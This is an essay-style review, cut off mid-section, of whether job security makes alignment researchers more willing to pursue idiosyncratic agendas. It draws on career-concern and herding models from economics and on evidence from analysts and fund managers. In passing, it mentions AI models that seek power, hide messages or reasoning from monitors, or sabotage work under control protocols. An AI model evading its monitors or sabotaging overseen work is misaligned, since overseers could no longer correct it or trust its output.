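# Job security and the willingness to pursue unusual AI alignment research

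## What the claim about job security and unusual research says

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on preventing harm from systems with the wrong aims. A research agenda is a connected set of problems and methods that one person or group pursues over years. Most alignment researchers depend on someone else for their next job or grant. Some suspect that this dependence narrows the field, because researchers in insecure posts keep to agendas that employers and funders already accept, while those in secure posts feel freer to leave them.

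In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, the pseudonymous tsvibt gives a strong version of the complaint. tsvibt, who has worked on the subject for about ten years, says that the most important problems are "illegible", roughly meaning hard for an outsider to recognise or grade, and that people who work on them are therefore less likely to find funding, jobs, mentors or collaborators. tsvibt warns that anyone mainly looking for a job should read a different guide, and acknowledges giving no evidence for these claims.

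For the claim about job security to hold, four things have to be true:

1. People early in their careers have the most to lose from an unusual choice of research.
2. A secure position removes that loss.
3. Researchers who have security use it to do unusual work.
4. The unusual work is worth having.

In economists' models of career concerns, people act partly to make future employers or funders think well of their ability. These models give some reason to expect young people to be cautious. There is also a little evidence from AI safety itself. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, by MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, reports 23 interviews held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers said they rely more on endorsements from researchers they already trust than on credentials or even publications. They mostly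 want people who can run experiments quickly on established agendas, though MATS suspects that people who set new agendas may be worth more. These are impressions from conversations, and they show what employers want, so they are only indirect evidence of what young researchers choose.

Job insecurity does not make every new researcher conventional. In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo sees many juniors who want to do "conceptual research", and he tells them to assume it is useless until it ends in code or theorems.

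Job security may also remove less of the loss than it appears to. As Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, a tenured professor still wants grants, prizes and the respect of colleagues. And someone who does feel free may use that freedom to take on administrative work or to continue with the same topic for another ten years.

The value of the unusual work is the hardest part of the claim to check, since work can be unusual because it is bad. The software company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers in 2024 and reported, in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, that they generally did not think existing agendas covered the space of plausible approaches well. This finding supports more variety in research, but it isn't evidence that any particular outsider's work is good.

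### Why alignment researchers disagree about what could work

Unusual alignment research departs from the field's accepted work, which several lists describe. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is an official list, with headings ranging from system evaluations to verification. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is an unofficial list that sorts the field into about 70 agendas. It labels many of them by "target case", the level of difficulty at which the work is supposed to help. An optimistic-case agenda can assume, for instance, that a model's written reasoning is faithful and that deception is hard for it, while a worst-case agenda has to work even if models seek power and hide messages from their overseers.

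Nobody knows how hard alignment is, because the systems that would settle the question do not exist yet or have only begun to. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, uses a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to the mathematical problem P versus NP. If alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that people can detect, it sits near the steam engine. Hubinger thinks that a difficulty on the level of Apollo is still very possible. People overseeing a system smarter than themselves cannot reliably check its work, so they lose the ground truth they need to correct it. When Hubinger wrote, in late 2025, people could still read what models were doing, and the misaligned behaviour they had found was easy to spot. Success with those models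 was therefore weak evidence about models that are harder to oversee.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak of OpenAI argues that the field needs ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to intent through repeated rounds of experiment. Barak does not believe that "one clever idea" is all that alignment lacks. tsvibt thinks that nobody is close to knowing how to look for a solution, and that researchers who stick to tidy empirical questions are studying what is easy to study rather than what is likely to solve the problem. If Barak is right, eccentric agendas mostly take labour away from useful work, whereas tsvibt's view implies that the accepted agendas do. Hubinger's position shows that someone can expect alignment to be difficult without favouring eccentric research. The remedies Hubinger lists include interpretability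 (the study of a model's internal workings) and control (getting useful work from a model that may be trying to sabotage it), and large AI companies already have teams working on both.

Surveys find the same split among wider groups of experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts, who fall into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities in AI reliability and security, experts' ratings of several foundational areas varied widely, particularly for tractability.

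Yet AE Studio found that alignment researchers were very accurate at predicting the community's overall view of each research direction. A researcher who leaves the accepted agendas therefore probably knows it, and can guess how a hiring manager will react.

### The positions from which people do alignment research

How much a researcher risks by choosing an unusual project depends on who judges the work, how often they judge it, and what happens if it fails. The table shows the typical arrangement for each position, but individual contracts vary a lot.

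| Position | Who judges the work | How often | After a failed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | Grant panels, reviewers, peers | At each paper or grant application; the post itself is no longer at stake | Keeps post and salary; may lose grants and students |
| Tenure-track professor | Department, university committee, outside referees | Periodic reviews, then one decision after several years | Has a thinner record at the decision; a refusal ends the job |
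| Doctoral student or postdoc | Supervisor, then the next employer | Continuously, and again when the place or contract ends | Finishes late or applies for jobs with less to show |
| Employee of an AI company | Managers, and staff who clear publications | At each performance review and each change of priorities | Usually moves to another project |
| Employee of a nonprofit | Research lead, with donors behind | In the course of work, and at each funding round | Moves to another project if the money holds |
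| Grant-funded independent researcher | A fund's grant managers | At each application, often yearly or sooner | Must persuade a funder again, with no salary meanwhile |
| Self-funded researcher | Nobody, formally | Never, until savings run out | Carries on at own expense |

Tenure is a permanent academic post, granted after a trial period of several years, from which the university can dismiss the holder only for serious cause. At the end of the trial, the professor is either promoted or has to leave, which Tripodi and colleagues call an "up-or-out" choice. The same contract therefore includes one of the positions in the table that cause the most anxiety, before the decision, and the safest position, after it.

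In alignment research, higher pay does not come with more freedom. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Universities partly make up for this with intellectual autonomy. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large policy, communications and legal staff reviews papers closely before release, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". This is one anonymous person's account, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given nearly the opposite one. Arb Research quotes him as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on".

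Company teams do change course. In his late 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explained how an interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved to problems it could test on current models. But Nanda leads that team, and its members changed direction together, so none of them had to do it alone.

Funders, as well as the research lead, judge the work of researchers at a nonprofit. Transformer reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of powerful AI, and that funders and researchers in the field often know each other socially. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) A few donors' opinions can therefore influence people at many organisations. Independent researchers, who have no employer, are exposed to those opinions directly. In a discussion of the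 Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations* (2023), one participant observed that prestige and tenure are part of a professor's compensation, and that this charitable fund cannot provide them and can replace them only with money.

Savings can provide some of the security of an employment contract. One reply to *The Inhumanity of AI Safety*, a satirical dialogue about researchers who are repeatedly told they chose the wrong problem, argues that leaving a leading AI company to work independently means a pay cut but not an enormous sacrifice. This is plausible for someone who leaves with valuable shares, and who may be more secure than an assistant professor, but much less plausible for a recent graduate.

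### Idiosyncratic, risky, novel and neglected

People who discuss unusual research often conflate four properties. Idiosyncratic research belongs to an agenda that few others in the field share, and its author chose it for reasons that colleagues cannot easily check. Risky research has a high chance of yielding nothing useful. Novel research differs from earlier science in its question, method or combination of sources. Neglected research has few people working on it relative to its importance.

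Suppose a researcher repeats a well-known experiment on deception with five AI models that nobody has tested. If the answer matters, the project is neglected. It isn't idiosyncratic, because any colleague can see the point of it. It also isn't novel, and it carries little risk because either result would be informative.

Headcounts alone can't distinguish neglected research from idiosyncratic research. Arb Research estimated in December 2025 that more than 500 full-time equivalents worked on "iterative alignment", which nudges models by optimising their output. It estimated 1 to 10 for tests of whether models can hide information in their written reasoning, and 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned. Both of the small agendas may be neglected. The tests are easy to justify, because a model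 that can hide its reasoning can evade its monitors. The case for the learning-theoretic agenda rests on a long series of mathematical judgements that few colleagues can assess, so it is much closer to idiosyncratic. Arb says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so its count probably leaves out the most idiosyncratic researchers.

### How researchers measure unusual work

The claim about job security mainly concerns idiosyncratic research, and no good measure of idiosyncrasy exists. The relevant studies use proxies, nearly all designed for financial analysts or university professors.

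**Distance from a consensus forecast** is a measure from finance. If analyst *i* predicts that a company will earn *Fᵢ* per share, and the other analysts predict *F̄* on average, the distance is |*Fᵢ* − *F̄*|. It is precise and easy to compute, but it doesn't show why the analyst differed from the others, which could be because of good private information, a mistake or a wish for attention. Choices of research agenda have no such common scale, though a survey like AE Studio's could supply a rough one.

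**The novelty score** measures how unusual a paper's combination of cited sources is. The usual method pairs up the journals in the paper's reference list and compares how often each pair occurs together across science with how often it would by chance. Each pair receives a z-score, which is negative if the pairing is rarer than chance. Tripodi and colleagues call a paper novel if the 10th percentile of its z-scores is below zero, meaning that at least about a tenth of its pairings are rarer than chance. A paper with a strange idea but ordinary references is therefore classed as conventional. The score is also hard to apply to alignment research, because much of it appears as posts on web forums, outside the journal records used to calculate such scores.

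**A move to a new topic** is measured against a researcher's own earlier work. Tripodi and colleagues take each professor's papers over eleven years, link any two that share references, and use an algorithm to divide the network into clusters. A cluster that appears only after tenure counts as a new topic, even if many other researchers already work on it. An alignment researcher who dropped an agenda that no one else was pursuing and joined the most crowded one would therefore count as having moved to a new topic.

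**The hit rate** is the share of a researcher's papers that rank among the most cited 5% of their field and year. Researchers cite work they find useful or fashionable, so citations are a poor guide to work they cannot yet judge. Bolder projects and reduced effort also both lower the hit rate, so a fall doesn't show which of them caused it.

**Stated willingness to take risks** is how much risk researchers say they would take. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham offered American professors a hypothetical grant of random size and length and asked how it would change their research strategy. The five options listed "Pursue riskier projects" separately from "Pursue projects less related to your current work", a distinction that is hard to see in publication records. Asking in advance also covers projects that would fail and never be published. But the answers are subjective,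 as Myers and Tham acknowledge, and don't commit the professors to anything. In *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023), Myers and colleagues acknowledge that professors may exaggerate their appetite for risk. Their survey also questioned each professor at only one point in time. If older professors answer differently from younger ones, experience may have changed them, or colleagues who would have answered otherwise may have left.

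## Why early-career researchers have most to lose by standing apart

Economists have two main explanations for why doing something unusual might be riskier for a newcomer than for an established colleague. First, employers know little about a newcomer, so each result changes their opinion a lot. Second, a mistake can look more like low ability and less like bad luck when nobody else made it. Economists have tested these ideas on security analysts, fund managers and economic forecasters, who leave long public records of their decisions. Nobody has run comparable tests on alignment researchers, so applying this evidence to them means extrapolating from finance.

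### How employers learn who is able

The standard model of career concerns comes from the economist Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). A worker has some ability *η* that nobody knows, including the worker. In each period *t* the worker produces a result

*yₜ = η + aₜ + εₜ*

where *aₜ* is effort and *εₜ* is luck. Employers see only the result. Economists call this hidden action: the people who give the rewards see results but not the effort or risk behind them.

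Employers can still learn something. They work out how much effort a sensible person in that job would make and subtract it, which leaves *zₜ = η + εₜ*, a noisy signal of ability. They then move their estimate of ability, *m*, part of the way towards the signal:

*mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + wₜ(zₜ − mₜ₋₁)*

The term in brackets is the surprise. The weight *wₜ* is the share of the surprise that employers put down to ability, with the rest put down to luck. If *h₀* is the precision of the original estimate (one divided by its variance) and *h* is the precision of each signal, then

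*wₜ = h / (h₀ + t·h)*

If the original estimate and each signal are equally precise, the weight is 1/(*t* + 1), so the first project moves the estimate by half of the surprise and the tenth moves it by 1/11. If employers rate a newcomer at 50 on some scale and her first project comes in at 30, her rating drops to 40. A researcher with nine earlier projects and the same rating would drop only to about 48 if her tenth came in at 30.

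Employers compete for workers, so pay rises and falls with their estimate of a worker's ability. This gives a newcomer a strong reason to work hard even without a bonus, but the reason weakens as the estimate becomes more certain. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) fixed some mathematical errors in this part of the model, and the results stayed qualitatively the same.

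The estimate settles only if ability stays constant. Holmström also considered workers whose ability drifts. Older results then become less informative, and the weight on new ones levels off above zero. If the drift between projects has a tenth of the variance of luck, the weight never falls below about 27%. In a field that changes quickly, senior people's reputations may be less settled than the constant-ability version implies.

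The large weight on new results makes a newcomer cautious only if a loss would hurt her more than an equal gain would help. Her rating can rise as far as it can fall, and on average it stays the same, so if she cared only about average future pay, she would be indifferent to the gamble. Losses hurt more than gains help when people have little savings, or when employers dismiss anyone whose rating falls below a cutoff. If the cutoff is 45, the newcomer in the example loses her job while her experienced colleague keeps hers. But a cutoff can also encourage gambling. A newcomer whose rating is already 40 will lose her job if she produces an ordinary result, so she can keep it only through a surprising success.

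### Why a lone error looks worse than a shared one

In Holmström's model, employers judge each worker separately. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, considered what happens when employers can compare one person's choice with another's. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment. Each gets a private signal, good or bad, about whether the investment will pay. Able managers get informative signals and the others get noise, but neither manager knows which kind she is. Both care only about how able employers think they are. Employers see what each manager chose and how the investment turned out.

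In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two able managers tend to get similar signals about an investment because both are picking up evidence about it. Their signals tend to agree even when they are wrong, since an unpredictable event can mislead every competent person at once. Less able managers respond to noise, which is unrelated from one manager to another. Agreement is therefore a sign that both managers are able, and disagreement suggests that at least one of them isn't.

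For example, suppose that half of all managers are able. Able managers always get the same signal as each other, and it is right three times out of four. The other managers might as well toss coins. If both managers follow their own signals, Bayes' rule gives the following chances that the second one is able:

| First manager | Second manager | Chance that the second manager is able |
|---|---|---|
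| Right | Right | 64% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50% |
| Wrong | Right | 50% |
| Right | Wrong | 17% |

The second manager started at 50%, so in this example a shared error doesn't lower her standing, while a lone error lowers it drastically. Being right alone doesn't raise it.

Suppose that her signal contradicts the first manager's choice, and she cannot tell which is right. If she follows her signal, she can expect a reputation halfway between 50% and 17%, or about 33%. If she copies, her reputation stays at 50%, because the market knows she would have copied whatever her signal was. So she copies, and nobody benefits from her information. This is called reputational herding, which means copying others because being wrong alone harms one's reputation more than being wrong in company.

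Agreement between able people strengthens herding, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper that herding can occur without it. Suppose the managers' errors are independent. Once the first manager has invested, the investment looks more likely to pay off. The second manager wants the market to think she received whichever signal will turn out to be correct, so she may invest even if her own signal was bad. She lacks a reason to herd only when the market starts from one exact belief about the investment (even odds, in the symmetric case), which Scharfstein and Stein happened to assume. If enough managers decide in turn, some are certain to herd.

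People who aren't worried about their reputation may copy each other too. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this statistical herding. Suppose two colleagues have already chosen the same option, apparently based on their own information, and your information points the other way. If all three of you are equally well informed, their two signals outweigh yours, and it makes sense to follow them. The next person learns nothing from your choice, so it makes sense for them to follow too. Job security wouldn't prevent this. A tenured professor who sees several capable colleagues adopt an agenda has some evidence that it is good, and may join them for that reason alone.

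Knowing one's own ability weakens reputational herding. Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse a version in which each manager has a private hint about whether she is able. Again suppose that half of all managers are able and that able managers always see the same thing. A manager with a promising hint will contradict her predecessor only if the hint puts her chance of being able above two thirds. If managers' errors were independent and able managers were right three times in four, a 53% chance would be enough. Once promising managers start to dissent, dissent becomes a mark of ability, and some unpromising managers imitate it by contradicting their predecessors for no good reason, which the economists call antiherding.

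Jeffrey Zwiebel's 1995 model of corporate conservatism gives another reason to stay with the majority. When many managers use the same technology, employers can compare their results and cancel out the luck they share. A manager who adopts a different technology, even a better one, loses that comparison, and her employer's estimate of her ability becomes noisier. In this model, managers with middling reputations avoid new methods because a noisy estimate might fall below the line for dismissal. The risk matters less to very good managers, who are well above that line, and to very bad ones, who would probably be dismissed anyway.

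### Seniority can work in either direction

*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) describes two opposing effects of seniority. Employers know more about an older person's ability, so one bad call matters less and the person has less need to follow the consensus. But an older person may also have more to lose if dismissed, because the job pays better and fewer working years remain in which to start again. Theory can't determine which effect is larger. If an unusual choice adds ten percentage points to a newcomer's risk of dismissal and two points to a veteran's, the veteran still has more at stake if her job is worth over five times as much to her as the newcomer's is to the newcomer.

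*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Scharfstein and Stein. In their model, managers know how good their own information is and want to look like fast learners. Good information justifies a strong reaction, so young managers exaggerate what they have seen and depart too far from the common view. Later the same wish makes them stubborn, because changing course would mean admitting that their earlier judgement was poor. *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* found some evidence of such stubbornness. Analysts whose forecasts were far from the consensus and proved wrong revised their forecasts for the rest of the year by less than analysts who had been near the consensus. If alignment researchers behave like this, an older researcher may have an unusual agenda because they refuse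 to give up on an early bet, so the agenda wouldn't show that job security had made them bolder.

### Evidence from security analysts

Security analysts forecast companies' earnings per share, and a database called I/B/E/S records their forecasts. Economists can use it to see how far each analyst's forecasts were from the consensus and whether the analyst was still in the database a year later.

Hong and colleagues found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. At similar levels of accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, issued their forecasts later and revised them more often. This is the most direct support for the idea that newcomers are penalised more for standing apart, because the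 study found both the penalty and the behaviour it should produce.

The penalty may be fairly small. In a 2015 master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, Marcelino repeated the test on 31,982 observations from 1983 to 2013. In an average year, 10.6% of analysts left the database. Among inexperienced analysts, the boldest 5% were about 3 percentage points more likely to leave, although the estimate was only weakly significant. The penalty was about 1 point smaller for experienced analysts, so on these figures experience removed only part of it. The comparison is also narrow, because Marcelino needed three years of forecasts to score an analyst and counted anyone with at least four years as experienced.

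The penalty for boldness also changed over time. Before 2003, the boldest 10% of analysts were nearly 5 percentage points more likely to leave than the rest, but afterwards the difference vanished. By then American regulators had introduced rules to reduce conflicts of interest between analysts and the investment banks that employed them. Marcelino notes that other changes may also have contributed. How much boldness endangers a career seems to depend partly on how the industry is organised.

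Leaving the database is an imperfect measure of dismissal, because some analysts leave for better jobs at investment funds. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) avoided part of this problem by tracking the moves of 12,336 analysts between more and less prestigious brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. Extremely inaccurate analysts were about 62% more likely than others to move down to a less prestigious house, and extremely accurate ones were about 52% more likely to move up.

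The direction of an analyst's departure from the consensus also mattered. Among analysts of equal accuracy, those who were often more optimistic than the consensus were 38% less likely to move down and 90% more likely to move up. Hong and Kubik attribute this to optimistic forecasts helping brokerage houses sell shares and win banking business. So employers rewarded departures from the consensus that helped their business.

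Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, defined boldness differently, calling a revised forecast bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both. Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they were experienced, had been accurate in the past, worked for large brokerage houses or followed few industries. Bold forecasts were also more accurate than herding ones, which suggests that they contained information that cautious analysts were holding back.

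But boldness is also connected with past accuracy, which makes the effect of experience harder to interpret. Clement and Tse's result is consistent with experience reducing the fear of dismissal, but it would also appear if poor analysts left the profession and those who remained were bold because they were good.

A difference between young and old analysts does not show that analysts herd overall. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average give too much weight to their private information, which is the opposite of herding, and more so when their forecast is more favourable than the consensus. This is compatible with the age difference, because young analysts may stay closer to the consensus than old ones do and still stray from it more than their information justifies.

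### Evidence from fund managers and forecasters

In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison studied American growth-oriented funds in the early 1990s. Poor returns were more likely to get a young manager fired than an older one, as Holmström's model implies if employers are still learning about the young. The way dismissal depended on returns also gave young managers a reason to avoid risks that their competitors weren't taking. They did take less of this risk, and they held more conventional portfolios.

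Owen Lamont's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (1995) is about economists who predict national output and similar quantities. Using forecasts that *Business Week* collected at the end of each year, Lamont found that forecasters made more radical predictions as they became older and better established. These predictions were generally less accurate.

This result supports the claim that security encourages people to stand apart, but it gives less reason to hope that they will use their freedom well. Clement and Tse's bold analysts were more accurate than their cautious colleagues, whereas Lamont's radical forecasters were less accurate. One possible explanation is that analysts who follow a few companies often learn things others don't know, while people forecasting the whole economy mostly look at the same public statistics. If so, an economic forecast that is far from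 the others is more likely to be a bid for attention.

Two studies go against the idea that established people are bolder. In *Herding Among Investment Newsletters* (1999), John Graham examined which newsletter writers followed the recommendations of Value Line, a prominent investment adviser. Writers were more likely to follow Value Line if they had high reputations or low ability. Graham argued that people with a good reputation stay with the herd because that is the safest way to protect it. This is the second of the effects that Hong and colleagues described, and it seems to have been the stronger one here.

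Nicole Boyson found something similar in *Implicit Incentives and Reputational Herding by Hedge Fund Managers* (2010). Managers moved closer to their peers as their careers went on, and senior managers herded more than junior ones. Senior managers had good reason to herd, because their funds were more likely to fail when they departed from the herd, and they attracted no more money from investors than junior managers who did the same.

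Boyson's result may reflect how hedge funds work. A senior manager often has personal wealth in the fund and earns fees that depend on its survival, so seniority brings a larger stake without a guaranteed job. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) point out in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that pay and terms of employment can themselves reward imitation. An analyst at a large brokerage house is in a different position from a fund manager with the same years of experience.

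On balance, the evidence from analysts, mutual fund managers and economic forecasters suggests that newcomers are more cautious. Graham's and Boyson's results show that caution doesn't always decline with age. They also suggest that age and reputation are poor substitutes for security, since a famous person can still have a lot to lose. None of these studies compared people with guaranteed jobs to people without them.

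### How far the evidence applies to alignment research

Herding can occur wherever people watch each other's decisions. Devenow and Welch (1996) give "what research to work on" as an everyday example. They also warn that people may act alike because they received the same information. If fifty alignment researchers take up an agenda in the same year, they may be copying one another or may all have read the same striking result.

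The two fields differ most in how quickly anyone finds out who was right. A company reports its earnings within months of an analyst's forecast. An alignment agenda may concern systems that nobody has built, and if it is abandoned or the systems turn out differently, it may never be shown right or wrong.

This probably makes dissent harder for people who have good reasons for it. Suppose the second of the two managers is 90% sure that she is right and the first is wrong. If the outcome will become public, she can expect a reputation of about 47% after dissenting, close to the 50% she started with. If it will never become public, she is judged only on having disagreed, and her reputation falls to 33%. Her confidence doesn't help her, because nothing will prove her right. The lack of a public outcome also protects people with bad ideas, because nothing will prove them wrong and they can keep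 the respect of anyone who already agrees with them.

Researchers also produce fewer results than analysts. The analysts in Hong and Kubik's study followed about nine companies in an average year, and could make a bold forecast for one while staying near the consensus on the rest. A young researcher may have only one project. At one project a year, with the weights in the earlier example, the weight on a new result takes ten years to fall to 1/11. Each new result may therefore have a large effect on reputation until much later in a researcher's career than in an analyst's.

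Colleagues also find it hard to judge idiosyncratic research, and this may be the young researcher's main risk. In Holmström's model, it makes the signal less precise. If the signal from a newcomer's first project has a quarter of the usual precision, employers revise their estimate of the newcomer's ability by 1/5 of the gap between the result and what they expected, instead of 1/2. Success and failure both affect that estimate less, so a newcomer who needs to impress someone has wasted a year. This fits tsvibt's complaint about "illegible" problems better than the story of the lone error does.

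Alignment researchers also belong to several camps, and a project that looks eccentric to one may be ordinary in another. The consensus that matters to a young researcher is probably the opinion of whoever controls their next job. Hong and Kubik's finding about optimism suggests that even this person may welcome some departures. An AI company might welcome an unusual agenda that seemed likely to make its products more useful, but be less receptive to an equally unusual one that implied it should stop selling them. This is only an analogy, since nobody has measured how AI companies respond to either kind of agenda.

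Accuracy is a poor guide to the value of unusual research. Someone who relies on a forecast needs that forecast to be right, but a research field can benefit from ten agendas even if nine fail, provided that the tenth works and somebody notices. So neither Lamont's finding that established forecasters become less accurate nor Clement and Tse's finding shows whether established researchers use their freedom well.

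Finally, nearly everyone in these studies already had a job. Many young people who want to do alignment research don't have one, and an applicant who would be rejected even with a competent, conventional project loses little by trying a strange one. This may partly explain why Richard Ngo meets so many junior people who want to do conceptual research. The finance evidence applies better to a postdoc who hopes for a renewed contract or a new employee who wants to stay.

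## How a secure job changes the incentive to take risks

A researcher who will lose her job if a project fails has more at stake than the project, and this can change which project she chooses. In a hypothetical example, she has a year to spend on one of two projects. The safe one has a 90% chance of a result worth 1, and the risky one has a 20% chance of a result worth 8. On average the safe project yields 0.9 and the risky one 1.6, so anyone who cared only about results would choose the risky one.

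Suppose that she cares about results and also values her job at *J*, measured in the same units. If her employer keeps her only after a success, she can expect

- 0.9 + 0.9*J* from the safe project
- 1.6 + 0.2*J* from the risky project.

The risky project adds 0.7 in results but cuts her chance of keeping the job by 70 percentage points, so she takes it only if she values the job, *J*, at less than one ordinary result. A researcher with a guaranteed job keeps the job whatever happens, so she always prefers the risky project.

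A very high bar for keeping the job reverses this. If the employer kept only people with a result worth 8, the insecure researcher would choose the risky project however much she valued the job. Some graduate students may be in this position. In *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026), the biologist Carl Bergstrom says he used to advise students to play it safe. One recently replied that the academic job market was almost impossible to win at, so it made sense to gamble "quite aggressively".

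### Why a contract for exploration tolerates early failure

Exploration means trying a line of work whose return is unknown instead of continuing one known to produce results. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out how an employer can pay someone to explore when it can't observe what they do.

In Manso's model, the job lasts two periods, and each ends in success or failure. In each period, the employee can use a familiar method, try a new one or do nothing. In the standard example, the familiar method succeeds 50% of the time, and an idle employee succeeds 25% of the time by luck. The new method's estimated chance of success starts at 30%, then rises to 70% if it works in the first period or drops to about 13% if it fails. Exploring means trying the new method in the first period, then keeping it if it worked or going back to the familiar one if it failed.

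With these numbers, exploring produces 0.86 successes on average over the two periods, while the familiar method produces 1. But after the trial, each further period yields 0.56 successes on average instead of 0.5. Exploring therefore produces more successes in total once four later projects have used what the trial taught. Those may be other people's projects, so an employer can want exploration even when the person doing it should expect fewer successes.

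Manso derived the cheapest contract that produces each kind of behaviour. If both methods take the same effort, and a period's effort costs the employee 1, Manso's formulas give these total payments:

| First period | Second period | Contract for the familiar method | Contract for exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 8 | 13.3 |
| Failure | Success | 4 | 4.7 |
| Failure | Failure | 0 | 0.7 |
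| Success | Failure | 4 | 0 |

The contract for the familiar method is ordinary pay for performance, at 4 per success. Under it, an employee can expect to earn 4 from the familiar method and 3.44 from exploring, so she doesn't explore. The contract for exploring pays nothing for an early success followed by a failure, because the familiar method is more likely to produce an early success. Someone who fails twice earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails, because early failure is evidence of having tried the new method, which fails 70% of the time at first, compared with 50% for the familiar one. The payment for failure has to stay small, since an idle employee fails even more often, and the large payment for two successes gives employees a reason to work.

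Manso finds that an employer should pay for early failure only when the new method is very likely to fail at first. Otherwise, a large enough reward for late success is sufficient. His model has only two outcomes, success and failure. If the new method could also produce a spectacular early success, the contract might reward that too.

A series of one-period contracts works well for the familiar method but badly for exploration. If the employer pays for success this period, the employee uses the familiar method, and if the employer pays for failure, she does nothing. In Manso's example, short contracts can produce exploration only if the new method takes less than about 28% as much effort as the familiar one. To encourage exploration, the employer has to promise in advance to reward late success, and the employee has to believe the promise. This is consistent with Myers and Tham's survey,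 in which longer grants increased tenured professors' willingness to take risks more than that of professors without tenure.

Job security isn't always part of the best contract. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness, but it also makes the familiar method more attractive. If the employee is mainly tempted by the familiar method, the employer should promise to keep her even when it would later be cheaper to let her go. Manso gives tenure in business and academic research departments as an example of such a promise. If the employee is mainly tempted to do nothing, the employer should be quicker to dismiss her.

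Ederer and Manso tested these ideas in a laboratory experiment in which participants had to find the best location for a lemonade stand. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 40% of those on pay for performance ended with the best location, compared with 60% on a fixed wage and 80% on a contract that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. The fixed wage is the closest of the three to simple job security, but participants did best when security was combined with a reward for later success. Running a lemonade stand is very different from a research career, though, and these participants found out quickly how well they were doing.

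The employee in Manso's model must also learn whether the new method is working in order to know when to abandon it. Manso's contract rewards late success, but it may never be clear whether an alignment agenda has worked, so an employer who copied the contract might have no success to reward.

Employees may also doubt that an employer really welcomes failure. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. Its target failure rate was 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to sell themselves to the rest of the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

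### Why failure could mean boldness or idleness

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, applied similar reasoning to scientists, who mostly answer to other scientists. In their model, a researcher chooses how risky a project to take on, *r*, and how much effort to put into it, *e*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking risks isn't unpleasant in itself, but effort is. The project produces a result of value *v*, which is zero if she can't publish it. A riskier project is less likely to produce anything publishable, but its publishable results are worth more on average. Extra effort makes a good result more likely.

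The scientific community sees the value of a scientist's results (*v*) but not the risk (*r*) or effort (*e*) behind them. Economists who study contracts call this a hidden-action problem, though here risk is hidden as well as effort. Gross and Bergstrom point out that a scientist's CV lists papers but not hours worked or risky projects that failed. A supervisor may know more, but Gross and Bergstrom argue that academic supervisors mostly reward what the wider community values.

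The community chooses a reward schedule *w*(*v*), which sets how much money, prestige and employment each result earns. Better results can't earn less than worse ones, and the total can't exceed what the public provides in return for the community's output. The researcher then chooses *r* and *e* to maximise

*E*[*u*(*w*(*v*))] − *c*(*e*)

where *E* is an average over the possible results, *u* is how much she values a reward and *c* is the cost of effort to her. Each extra unit of reward is worth less to her than the previous one, so she dislikes gambling with her livelihood.

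In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a project with effort *e* and risk *r* has a chance *e*(1 − *r*) of yielding something publishable, and publishable results are worth *r* on average. Average output is therefore *e* × *r* × (1 − *r*). It peaks at 0.25, when everyone works at full effort (*e* = 1) on projects with *r* = 0.5. They set the utility of pay to *u*(*w*) = √*w* and the disutility of effort to *c*(*e*) = 0.1*e*².

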